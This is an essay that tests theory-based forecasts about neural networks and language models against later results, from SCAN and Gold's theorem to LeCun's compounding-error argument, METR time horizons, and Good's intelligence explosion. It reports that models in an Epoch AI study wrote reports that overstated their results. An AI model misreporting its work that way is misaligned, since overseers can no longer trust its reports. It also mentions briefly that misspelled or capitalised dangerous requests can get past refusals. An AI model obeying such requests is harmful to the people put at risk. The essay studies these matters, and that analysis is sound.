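Eponon and colleagues make the forecast explicitly. They argue that current systems fail to recombine familiar parts because of their architecture rather than their size. They compare techniques such as having a model write out intermediate steps to Ptolemy's special assumption, since these techniques produce systematic behaviour that the architecture does not guarantee. That may be a fair complaint about networks as an explanation of the mind, but it is a poor basis for a forecast, because engineers don't need that guarantee.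 Eponon and colleagues also cite the difficulty of the ARC puzzles, which test abstract pattern-finding, as support for their diagnosis, although an OpenAI model had scored 87.5 per cent on the original version in December 2024.

### SCAN and its successors

The auxiliary assumption is testable. In 2018 the cognitive scientist Brenden Lake and the linguist Marco Baroni published SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands in a small artificial language. A network has to translate each command into a sequence of actions. For example, "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP, and "jump around left" means turning left and jumping, four times over. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which were standard at the time and read a command one word at a time. They varied which commands they held back for testing.

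| Commands held back | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth | Over 99% |
| Those needing longer action sequences than any in training | 20.8% |
| All combinations containing "jump", which appeared in training only on its own | 1.2% |

The networks had learned "walk twice", "run twice" and "jump", but almost never managed "jump twice", which a three-year-old would find easy. This was strong evidence for the auxiliary assumption as applied to those networks, which had been trained only on SCAN. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a follow-up from the same year in which similar networks correctly interpreted "jump around right", a phrase absent from their training data, but still did very badly on commands longer than those they had been trained on.

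Large language models later overcame the difficulty with length. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google gave a model 14 worked examples and had it break each command into shorter ones. It got over 99 per cent of the long commands right, compared with 16 per cent when it reasoned step by step without breaking them up. The model wrote its answers in a compact notation that a small program then expanded into actions, so a defender of built-in symbolic structure could argue that the result depended partly on symbolic processing.

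In 2023 Lake and Baroni wrote in *Nature* that they had answered Fodor and Pylyshyn. They used meta-learning, training a network on many small learning problems so that it got better at learning new ones. Each problem was a miniature language with four words for coloured discs and three words for operations on them. For example, if "fep" means a red disc and "blicket" means "three times", then "fep blicket" means three red discs. The network saw some phrases with their meanings, then had to interpret a new phrase that applied an operation to a colour word it had seen only on its own. After 100,000 practice languages, one version of the network made no mistakes on Lake and Baroni's main test. The 25 people who took the test were right about 81 per cent of the time.

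Goodale and Mascarenhas tested this version on other phrases and rules:

- They gave it 100 new phrases from the same kind of language, and varied which nonsense word went with which meaning. It was always right on 51 phrases, sometimes right on 24 and never right on 25.
- On one phrase its accuracy depended on which colour it had seen only on its own. It was right 62 per cent of the time when that colour was green but 16 per cent when it was yellow.
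- The practice languages contained only operations that produced between two and eight discs. The network could not learn to repeat a disc nine times, or even once, and it could not copy such an answer when the answer was among its examples.
- When they trained a new network without any operations that produced four discs, it could not reliably learn "four times", although it had practised three and five.

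The last failure is the most damaging, because someone who understands repetition should be able to fill in the missing number. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, had already found that 179 of Lake and Baroni's 200 validation languages used a combination of operations that also appeared in training, so the network might have memorised many of the patterns. On its three worst languages, the network was right only 41, 52 and 54 per cent of the time.

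Lake and Baroni's claim to have answered the challenge was therefore premature. But Goodale and Mascarenhas also go beyond their evidence when they conclude that current networks without special built-in constraints do not behave systematically. They tested only a small network that had learned just this game, and retrained versions of it. Their one figure for a large language model, GPT-4's score of 58 per cent on the task, comes from Lake and Baroni. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would do better, but they did not test any.

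Lake has since co-written a more favourable assessment. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025), Griffiths, Lake and colleagues argue that large language models combine familiar ideas in new ways about as well as people do, when judged by the same standards. For example, a model can write a Shakespearean poem proving that there are infinitely many primes, a combination unlikely to appear in its training data. About 67 per cent of the sentences that GPT-2, a much weaker model, produced had a grammatical structure found nowhere in its training data. They acknowledge that a gap remains. For instance, misspelling or capitalising a dangerous request can lead a model to answer it when it should refuse.

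Woydt and colleagues argue that networks have not yet learned to be systematic, but their disagreement with Griffiths and colleagues is partly about the standard. Woydt and colleagues want a training method that reliably produces systematic behaviour, whereas Griffiths and colleagues want behaviour comparable to that of people, who also make unsystematic mistakes. The second, lower standard is the right one for judging the forecast that networks would be unable to reason or use language, and by that standard the forecast failed.

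### The poverty of the stimulus and Gold's theorem

The linguist Noam Chomsky made a parallel argument about language, known as the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. To turn "The man who is tall is in the room" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. A child who had heard only simpler sentences, such as "The man is in the room", might conclude that the rule is to move the first "is". That would produce "Is the man who tall is in the room?", a mistake that children hardly ever make. Chomsky argued that what children hear is compatible with too many grammars for them to learn the right one by general methods alone, so they must be born with knowledge of what grammars can be like.

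Many cognitive scientists thought that the computer scientist E. Mark Gold had given the argument a mathematical basis in 1967. In his model, a learner receives an endless stream of grammatical sentences and guesses the language after each one. It has learned the language if it eventually makes the right guess and never changes it. Gold proved that for some collections of languages, no single learner can learn every language in the collection.

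For an example, let L₁ contain "It is cold" and "It is very cold". L₂ also allows two "very"s, L₃ allows three, and so on, while L∞ allows any number. A malicious teacher can defeat any learner as follows:

1. Present sentences from L₁ until the learner guesses L₁, then sentences from L₂ until it guesses L₂, and continue in this way.
2. If the learner always moves on to the next language, the stream as a whole comes from L∞, and the learner never settles on an answer.
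3. If at some stage n the learner never settles on Lₙ, perhaps because it has jumped ahead to L∞, keep presenting sentences from Lₙ for ever. The learner then fails to learn Lₙ.
4. If the learner does settle on Lₙ but will not move on when it hears sentences from Lₙ₊₁, keep presenting those for ever. The learner then fails to learn Lₙ₊₁.

Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, shows that people have often misread the theorem. It concerns whether a learner can identify the right language from a collection, not whether any single language is too complex to learn. Even an infinite collection is easy if its languages share no sentences, because the first sentence identifies the language. The theorem also applies to every learner, including those with biases or limited memory, so it gives no reason to think that a child could succeed where a neural network must fail.

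The argument from Gold's theorem to innate knowledge is that children do learn their languages, so they must be considering only a restricted set of possible languages. Johnson objects that this argument uses "learn" in two different senses. Gold's learner has unlimited time, but it must find exactly the right language from every possible input stream, including one chosen to deceive it. A child has only a few years, but needs to cope only with normal surroundings and arrive at something close enough. By one estimate, this takes about 4.3 million sentences. Johnson compares Gold's theorem to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which doesn't stop anyone from adding up a bill on a calculator. Chater and Vitányi, in *'Ideal learning' of natural language*, prove positive results for an idealised learner that hears only grammatical sentences and favours the simplest account of them.

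Even if the poverty of the stimulus shows that children have innate grammatical knowledge, it implies a limit on machines only if they learn from as little language as children do. Griffiths and colleagues estimate that a person learns from 10 million to 100 million words, whereas developers train large language models on trillions. Griffiths and colleagues also report that models trained on a human-sized amount have much less impressive linguistic abilities. This gives some support to Chomsky's view of children, but developers could still build machines that write good English by training them on far more text.

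### Chomsky and impossible languages

In March 2023 Chomsky and two co-authors dismissed ChatGPT in *The New York Times*. They suggested that such programs might well misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John refuses to talk to people, when it means that nobody can reason with him. Current models interpret the sentence correctly. Chomsky and his co-authors mainly objected that language models "are incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible", by which they meant that the models are just as good at learning languages no human could learn as they are at learning real ones. In a sense this objection, that networks learn too much, is the opposite of Fodor and Pylyshyn's.

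The psychologist Steven Piantadosi replied that language models refute Chomsky's whole approach. They acquire grammar from text without anyone building it in, and they learn grammar and meaning together, which Chomsky's theories keep largely separate. The models refute the claim that no general learning method could master grammar from examples, but they don't show that children learn in the same way. Piantadosi accepted that the models need far more language than children do.

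Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, tested the objection about impossible languages. They trained small GPT-2 models on ordinary English and on altered versions of it. Some versions shuffled the words of each sentence, either at random or by a fixed rule, and some reversed all or part of the sentence. In others, the marker showing whether a verb is singular or plural came four words after the verb, because linguists think that no human language has rules that count words. They measured learning by perplexity,

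perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(wᵢ | the preceding words)),

where N is the number of words or pieces of words in the test text. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely continuations. The models learned English more efficiently than the altered versions, and random shuffling was the hardest of all.

Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, used the same method on nine languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian, and found that GPT-2 usually learned the impossible version about as easily as the real one, and sometimes more easily. Difficulty varied more between real languages than between a language and its impossible versions. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) again reports an advantage for natural languages, so the result seems to depend on the details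 of the experiment.

Such differences may have causes other than a human-like preference. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) points out that the impossible languages that are hard for models to learn are more complex or more random. Shuffling words, for example, destroys information that any learner would need to predict the next word. Impossible languages with counting rules are a better test, but the evidence from them is mixed. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) adds that a preference for natural structure would not be surprising in models designed to learn natural languages.

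Chomsky and his allies were wrong to treat the matter as settled by definition, but they may be right that language models lack the restrictions of human learners. This would count against the models as theories of the human mind, but being able to learn other kinds of language would not make them worse at English.

### Gary Marcus's forecasts

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus did more than anyone to turn these arguments into forecasts about technology. Around 2000 he argued that neural networks merely associate examples and cannot master abstract rules. As evidence, he cited a network by Jeffrey Elman that had learned a small part of English grammar with 23 words. Marcus argued that it could not apply this grammar to new words. He was probably right about that network, but large language models can use an invented word correctly after reading a one-sentence definition.

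In 2012 Marcus compared deep learning (training networks with many layers) to a better ladder that would not necessarily reach the moon. Since then he has held that robust AI needs to combine networks with explicit symbols and rules. Unlike most critics, he has also published forecasts that others can check.

| Date | Forecast | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2018 and March 2022 | Deep learning is approaching, and then hitting, a wall | Wrong about progress in general |
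| May 2022 | In 2029 AI will still fail at least three of five tasks: following a film, following a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and converting any published proof into checkable form | Not yet due |
| December 2022 | GPT-4 will make foolish errors and state falsehoods fluently | Right |
| December 2022 | Developers will not be able to connect GPT-4's output reliably to other software | Partly right at its release, wrong about its successors |
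| March 2024 | By the end of 2024 several companies will have models as good as GPT-4, but there will be no massive advance | Right about the companies, debatable about the advance because of OpenAI's o1 |
| December 2024 | By the end of 2027 AI will manage fewer than eight of ten tasks, including Nobel-quality discoveries and Oscar-quality screenplays | Not yet due |

Marcus did well when he predicted that the next model would have the same kinds of fault as the last one. But these successes are weak evidence for his theory, since anyone who had used GPT-3 could have expected GPT-4 to make things up. His theory implied the stronger claim that networks would stop improving at reasoning until developers added symbolic components, which he expressed in his forecasts of a wall. A defender can point out that scaling alone ran into difficulties. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in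 November 2024 that the gains from scaling up the first stage of training had levelled off. But developers then made further progress largely by rewarding models for correct answers to hard problems, which is still a way of adjusting the parameters of a neural network.

Marcus's main reply is that the successful systems are the hybrids he called for. In 2025 he argued that OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 had vindicated him, because they did better when they could write and run code. Programming languages are symbolic systems. He can also point to the computer-checked mathematical proofs of late 2026, since a proof checker, a program that verifies each step of a formal proof, is a symbolic system too.

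The reply is partly right. Anyone who predicted in 2018 that networks would need no help from conventional software was wrong, and developers also use code and proof checkers to grade models' answers during training. But the hybrids differ somewhat from what the theory led people to expect. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument implies that the symbols must be inside the thinker, giving thoughts their structure. In today's systems, a neural network writes the code, determines when it runs and interprets the result, much as a person uses a calculator.

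Mathematics contests allow a fairly direct comparison between systems with and without symbolic tools. In July 2024, Google DeepMind tested two systems on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. The systems combined neural networks with a proof checker and a symbolic geometry program, and scored 28 points out of 42. A year later, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points on the new problems, writing their proofs in ordinary language without a proof checker. By 2025, then, networks could do long and precise reasoning without symbolic tools, though such tools may still make them more reliable.

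## The claim that predicting text cannot lead to understanding or long reasoning

The models that solved Olympiad problems in 2025 wrote their proofs one piece of text at a time. Two well-known arguments imply that the abilities of such a system should be limited. The first is that text alone cannot teach a machine what words mean, and the second is that small mistakes accumulate until a long answer is almost certain to be wrong. Each argument combines a claim about the nature of language models with a forecast of their abilities, and the claim can be true even if the forecast is false.

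### The octopus on the telegraph cable

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published the first argument in July 2020, in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). An oral history of the field in Quanta Magazine (2025) describes their paper as bringing a long dispute about "meaning" and "understanding" to a critical point.

Bender and Koller imagined two English speakers stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus that has never seen the land taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one islander. It handles small talk well. Later, the other islander asks for advice on building a coconut catapult she has invented, and then writes that a bear is chasing her and she has only sticks. Bender and Koller held that the octopus could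 not give useful help in either case.

They defined meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is what a speaker intends to communicate with it, which usually concerns something outside language. Understanding an expression means working out the speaker's intention. A language model's training text contains expressions but no intentions, so they concluded that training on it "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning".

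No test result could refute the conclusion that a system dealing only with form cannot understand language. As *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) points out, such a system fails to understand by definition. Julian Michael's essay *To Dissect an Octopus* makes a similar point, calling the catapult and bear examples in the octopus thought experiment "illustrative, not diagnostic".

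But the octopus story also contains a prediction. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, takes the argument to be that complicated questions would necessarily expose the octopus's shallow understanding. This prediction requires the additional assumption that a system without meaning in Bender and Koller's sense will answer badly in new situations.

### How later models did on the test prompts

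Bender and Koller prompted GPT-2 with the islander's plea about the bear and with simple arithmetic, such as "Three plus five equals". It gave no correct or useful answer to either. They believed the arithmetic was beyond any pure language model.

This was already false when they presented the paper. GPT-3 was trained only to predict text, and its developers had reported in May 2020 that, after seeing a few worked examples in the prompt, it got every two-digit addition in their test right and about 80 per cent of the three-digit ones.

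The bear prompt is harder to score because it has no single right answer. American park rangers advise people to fight back against a black bear but to play dead if a grizzly attacks. Current models can give this advice and explain how to use the sticks to look bigger.

A defender can fairly object that the octopus had read only the islanders' messages, which presumably never mentioned bears, while a language model has read thousands of accounts of bear attacks. A person who knew only what was in those messages would not be much help either. This objection defends the story but makes it a poor guide to language models. Developers train them on text about nearly everything people do, so few of the situations users describe are as new to them as the bear was to the octopus.

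*The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) distinguishes two meanings of "understanding": knowing how the parts of a language relate to one another, for which text is obviously enough, and being able to act in the world, which obviously requires motor skills as well. The paper also notes that an octopus that joins a conversation out of loneliness must already have some idea of what communication is.

### What a model can learn from form

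Kenneth Li and colleagues tested the underlying claim in 2022. They trained a small network on transcripts of the board game Othello, which consist only of the names of squares, such as "E3" and "D6". They gave it no information about the board or the rule that moves flip discs from one colour to the other. It learned to predict legal moves with an error rate of about 0.01 per cent. The researchers then trained a second, much smaller network to read the state of the board from the first one's internal activity, and it was wrong about only 1.7 per cent of squares. When they altered that activity to match a board with one disc's colour changed, the first network usually predicted the moves that would be legal on that board.

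The transcripts describe the board roughly as text describes the world, so this is good evidence that predicting form can lead a network to represent what the form is about. But Othello is a tiny world with exact rules, and the result doesn't show how far this happens with ordinary language.

There is some evidence that predicting text can lead to understanding. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reviews studies that compare models trained only on text with models trained only on images. Each model represents a thing as a long list of numbers. A simple linear transformation can closely align the two sets of lists, which suggests that patterns in text reflect how things in the world resemble one another. Bender and Koller could reply that the transformation connects words to images and is not part of the text model.

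According to Downes (2026), Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz distinguish three kinds of understanding in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. A model may have internal features that work like concepts, it may keep track of contingent facts about the world, or it may grasp a principle that unifies many facts. They argue that language models can achieve all three, but do so by running many mechanisms in parallel, whereas people prefer to settle on one simple principle.

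Bender has not changed her mind. At a public debate described in the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks*, she argued that language models do not really understand. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, lists them among "synthetic media generating machines". Her position is consistent with her definition of understanding, but that definition is no longer much help in predicting what the machines will be able to do. Ray Mooney, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, told Quanta that he had not realised a "very conceptually wrong model" could do amazing things if people trained it on enough data (reprinted in Tanglao, 2026).

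### The compounding-error argument

Yann LeCun made the second argument. He shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and ran AI research at Meta for many years, so unlike most critics of language models, he had no general doubts about neural networks. He objected to using them autoregressively, as language models do, which means predicting one token (a word or part of a word), adding it to the text, and predicting the next token from the result. *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* stresses that a model has no separate memory for keeping a plan between tokens, so it works from the text so far each time.

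Suppose that each token has a chance e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. The chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

If each token has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, an answer of 100 tokens is correct 37 per cent of the time, and one of 1,000 tokens only 0.004 per cent of the time. Better training can reduce the chance of error but not to zero. LeCun concluded in his slides for a seminar at New York University that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)", as quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

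The slides also included the words "assuming independence of errors", an important assumption. If a model got every step wrong on one problem in a hundred and every step right on the others, its average error rate per step would also be 1 per cent, but 99 per cent of its answers would be correct, however long they were. Real models are somewhere between this and independent errors, since they make most of their mistakes at a few difficult steps. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun had already granted that independence was a strong assumption when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him in 2024 whether a model's text might instead gravitate towards the truth.

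The formula also assumes that errors are never corrected. If the model or a checking program corrects a fraction r of the errors, the chance of success becomes (1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ. The table shows the results when e is 1 per cent.

| Steps | No errors repaired | 90% repaired | 99% repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |
| 10,000 | Practically zero | 0.005% | 37% |

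The chance of success still declines exponentially with length, so LeCun is right that correcting errors imperfectly only postpones the problem. But the same is true of people, and an accountant who gets one entry in a hundred wrong can still produce accurate books of 1,000 entries by checking that the totals agree. If this argument ruled out long tasks for language models, it would also rule them out for accountants.

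*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) accepts the algebra behind the exponential error formula. It argues that the formula is nevertheless false as a description of the systems people run if a model that allows recovery from errors fits the data better.

An older result about imitation gives LeCun's worry a better basis. In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed that if a learner copies an expert and errs at each step with probability ε, it can make up to about εT² mistakes in T steps. One mistake takes it into situations the expert never demonstrated, where it may keep making more. With an ε of 0.1 per cent and 100 steps, that is up to ten mistakes. A learner that also practises recovering from its mistakes can keep the number closer to εT, or 0.1. By this reasoning, a language model needs such practice too.

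Developers now provide this practice through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported in January 2025 that this method improved one of its models from 15.6 to 71 per cent on a mathematics contest. Nobody had shown the model how to check its work, but it began to stop, reconsider and try other approaches. Its answers also became many times longer, which should have made it less accurate if each extra token only added another chance of failure.

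### An object on a moved table

LeCun also made forecasts about particular abilities. In January 2022 he gave Fridman the example of an object on a table, which moves with the table when you push it. He thought no text in the world explains this, because everyone knows it, and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. GPT-4 answered such questions correctly in 2023.

LeCun had made the same mistake as Lenat, who thought that text could not teach a machine facts too obvious to print. Descriptions of waiters carrying trays of glasses, for instance, are indirect evidence that objects move with whatever is under them. LeCun's example was online by 2023, so a model might have memorised it, but that can't explain why models also give correct answers about a hat on a suitcase or a cat on a vacuum cleaner.

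*Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* covers a 2024 conversation in which LeCun said that language models could not understand the physical world, remember, reason or plan, or could do so only in a very primitive way. The claim about reasoning, at least, proved wrong within about a year.

### How long a task AI agents can complete

The compounding-error argument implies that language models should fail at long tasks, and since 2025 researchers have measured whether they do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, pays skilled people to complete software tasks and records how long they take. It gives the same tasks to AI agents, which are models that can run commands and see the results. METR then estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time.

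In March 2025 METR reported a time horizon of about an hour for the best public model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found that the figure had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In February 2026 it estimated about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The second figure is very uncertain (6 to 98 hours) because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. Unlike most jobs, the tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring. By December 2026 the best agents often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

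These measurements partly support LeCun's formula. The philosopher Toby Ord noticed in 2025 that METR's data fit fairly well with a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need for the task, which produces the same exponential decline as the formula. If that is right, a model should succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks about a third as long as its time horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5). METR's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about a quarter, 15 minutes out of 59.

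LeCun was roughly right about the shape of the curve but wrong to expect it to make the method fail. On Ord's model, an increase in the time horizon from one hour to 14.5 hours means the failure rate per minute fell by a factor of more than 14 in about a year. Developers achieved this without the major redesign that LeCun thought necessary.

### The proofs of November 2026

Mathematical proof should be close to the worst case for a system whose errors accumulate, because one false step can invalidate everything after it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis.

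The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. A standard formula, Li(x), estimates how many primes there are up to x. For x of at least 2,657, the hypothesis implies that the estimate is wrong by less than √x·ln x / (8π). For example, there are 78,498 primes up to a million. The formula overestimates this by about 130, and the hypothesis allows an error of about 550.

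The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. The next day, independent mathematicians used several proof checkers to confirm that every step was valid. A checker cannot tell whether the theorem in the code is really the Riemann hypothesis, so experts have to confirm that themselves, as Yates (2026) notes in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. Two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematics library endorsed the proof of the classical conjecture.

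*AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge directed Claude's work on the proof, starting in a simpler setting and then moving to one where he hoped to combine two ideas. By his account, Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. Nobody yet has a version of the proof that people can follow. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt to produce one ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop".

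Three days later Anthropic, followed by OpenAI, released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). The problem, open since the late 1970s, concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For the grid with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a grid of 20 rows, each has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ terms when written out in full, but a shortcut gives the determinant in a few thousand operations. The proofs establish that the permanent has no such shortcut, and that the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the grid. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called this "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year" in *VP ≠ VNP* (November 2026).

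LeCun's formula helps explain why the computer checking mattered. If each of the 17 million lines in the Riemann proof had an independent one-in-a-million chance of containing an undetected mistake, the chance that every line was right would be about one in 24 million. With a checker that rejects invalid steps, mistakes slow the work but do not end up in the finished proof.

### A training method that models could not invent

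AI systems have done much worse on some research problems without a checker of this kind. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method that matched a recent human-developed one they had not seen. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though they had prior knowledge of the method.

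This is a serious failure, and it shows that the mathematical results do not carry over to research in general, but it doesn't clearly support either theory. Training experiments give slow and noisy feedback, so a model can pursue a bad idea for a long time before finding out that it is bad. The overstated reports also suggest that the models were poor at noticing their own failures. That fits a version of LeCun's argument in which uncorrected errors are the main obstacle. But the models may have lacked a good idea, as most human researchers would have. Epoch AI also tested only one invention, which people chose because it had worked.

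### Whether these systems still count as text predictors

The main reply on behalf of both theories is that the successful systems do more than predict text. Developers train them further by reinforcement, give them tools and use programs to check their work. On this view, their success doesn't refute a claim about text prediction alone, much as Marcus holds that hybrid systems don't refute his claim about neural networks.

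The reply defends Bender and Koller's philosophical claim quite well. They accepted that a system might learn meaning from training data that included more than form, to the extent that the data represented speakers' intentions. A model rewarded when its program runs correctly gets information about what the program does, as well as how programs look. A model trained on people's ratings of its helpfulness has learned something about what they wanted. Many current models also learn from images. The reply does not defend the forecast about arithmetic, because GPT-3 had none of these extra sources of information.

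The reply is weaker for LeCun because his formula concerns how a model produces an answer, not how it was trained. A model trained by reinforcement learning still produces one token at a time, and its developers have not adopted the redesign he called for. He could say that proof checkers and other tools supply the correction the model lacks, which is largely true for the Riemann proof. But the models that scored 35 points at the 2025 Olympiad had no proof checker, and DeepSeek's model learned to correct itself in ordinary text.

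The narrower claim that predicting human text would not be enough by itself has held up. The largest gains in long reasoning came after developers added reinforcement learning. Anyone who forecast in 2022 that models trained only to predict text would remain unreliable at long tasks was probably right. But that forecast was little help in predicting what developers could achieve by starting from those models, which is what most people wanted to know.

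### LeCun's bet on world models

LeCun left Meta to start a company, AMI, with a reported $1 billion in initial funding. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun still considers language models useful but not a route to real intelligence. AMI is developing world models, systems that learn to predict what will happen in their surroundings, including the effects of their own actions.

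He argues that a four-year-old has learned more about the world by watching it than the largest chatbot has learned from all the text online. He usually estimates that a child of that age has been awake for about 16,000 hours and receives some two million bytes a second through the eyes, or roughly 10¹⁴ bytes in total. The text used to train a large language model is about the same size. But most of what a child sees in one second is almost identical to what she saw the second before, so the byte count overstates how much there is to learn. Blind children also grow up to be as intelligent as anyone else. The Straits Times' *The next AI race exposes the limits of language* (2026) notes that people in these debates often cite Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as evidence for the power of language, though she could still touch things.

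In a debate with LeCun that The Decoder describes, Adam Brown of Google DeepMind compared text prediction to evolution, in which a simple rule applied on a huge scale produces complicated results. LeCun replied that language models lack a basic understanding of physical reality. Predicting the next word is manageable because a model can assign a probability to every word in its vocabulary, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. His systems are therefore designed to predict an abstract summary of what comes next that leaves out the unpredictable details.

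In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun repeated that the next breakthrough would not come from language models. According to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he pointed out that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice, while nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere or a robot that can do new tasks without training. But he said language models do very well at programming and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences.

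This is a large concession, because programming and mathematics require long chains of steps in which a single mistake can ruin the result, so the compounding-error argument should apply to them especially strongly. "Predictable" is also an odd description of a proof that mathematicians had failed to find for 167 years. A more likely explanation is that a computer can check code and proofs with little computation, which makes it easy to train a model on them and to correct its errors.

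LeCun's claim about the physical world has held up better. Robots remain far behind people at ordinary housework, and a model that can explain what happens when you push a table may still be unable to clear it. Language models may help solve this problem, and their developers already use them to give robots instructions. In January 2025 LeCun predicted that within three to five years nobody in their right mind would use language models of the current kind as the central component of an AI system. That forecast falls due in January 2028 at the earliest.

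## Forecasts made from theory by early writers on AI risk

LeCun has also argued with people who expect advanced AI to be dangerous. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work on AI risk, quotes him as calling a "hard take-off" utterly impossible. In a hard take-off, an AI improves itself so fast that it becomes far more capable than any human within weeks or even hours. The people who first warned of this were reasoning about intelligent machines in general, long before anyone had built one that could hold a conversation. They also forecast when such machines would arrive and how people would build them, and we can now check many of those forecasts.

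### Good's intelligence explosion

The idea goes back to I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His argument has three steps:

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
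2. An ultraintelligent machine would therefore design machines better than people can, including machines better than itself.
3. Those machines could design still better ones, so there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

I. J. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

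"Unquestionably" is too strong, because the argument leaves out how much better each machine would be than the last. Suppose the first redesign raises a machine's ability by 10 points, and each later redesign adds r times the gain before it. If r is below 1, the total gain is 10/(1 − r), so ability levels off after rising 20 points if r is 0.5, or 100 points if r is 0.9. Ability grows without limit only if r is at least 1. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, identified the size of these successive gains as the key issue and called it the returns on cognitive reinvestment.

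The argument also doesn't imply a date, and Good based his dates on guesses about cost. In a 1962 passage that Muehlhauser reprints, Good wrote that the main problem was perhaps to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, people could then probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby, and "a further small percentage increase in cost" would produce a baby Newton, which they could educate and ask to design a larger machine. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978 and cost about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten.

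In his 1965 paper, I. J. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine "more probable than not" by the end of the century. By 1970 his estimate was about 1994, plus or minus ten years, which was 16 years later than the date he had given in 1962. The 1970 range ended in 2004 without such a machine.

Good assumed that machines of ordinary intelligence were only a few engineering steps away and that getting from there to genius would take little more. He thought it fairly probable that people who could build a machine of ordinary ability could also build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost. The first assumption was wrong by decades. The evidence on the second is mixed. Chess programs took 30 years to get from creditable tournament play to beating the world champion, while go programs took only a year or two from beating a professional to beating everyone. The intelligence explosion argument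 has not failed, because it concerns what happens after someone builds an ultraintelligent machine, and nobody had done so by 2004.

His description of the machine has aged much better than his dates. He expected "a very large artificial neural net" that would learn partly by positive and negative reinforcement, as a child does. It would need to be very good at ordinary language, but its designers would not have to solve every problem about meaning first, because the network could learn meanings for itself. Good was writing this at about the time that Bar-Hillel dismissed speculation about learning machines. (He also suggested connecting the artificial neurons by tiny radio transmitters, which nobody does.)

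Good's paper on the ultraintelligent machine opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one soon. His later paper, *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), proposed an association to deal with the dangers. According to James Barrat, who interviewed him, Good wrote in 1998 that he suspected "survival" in the earlier paper's opening sentence should be "extinction".

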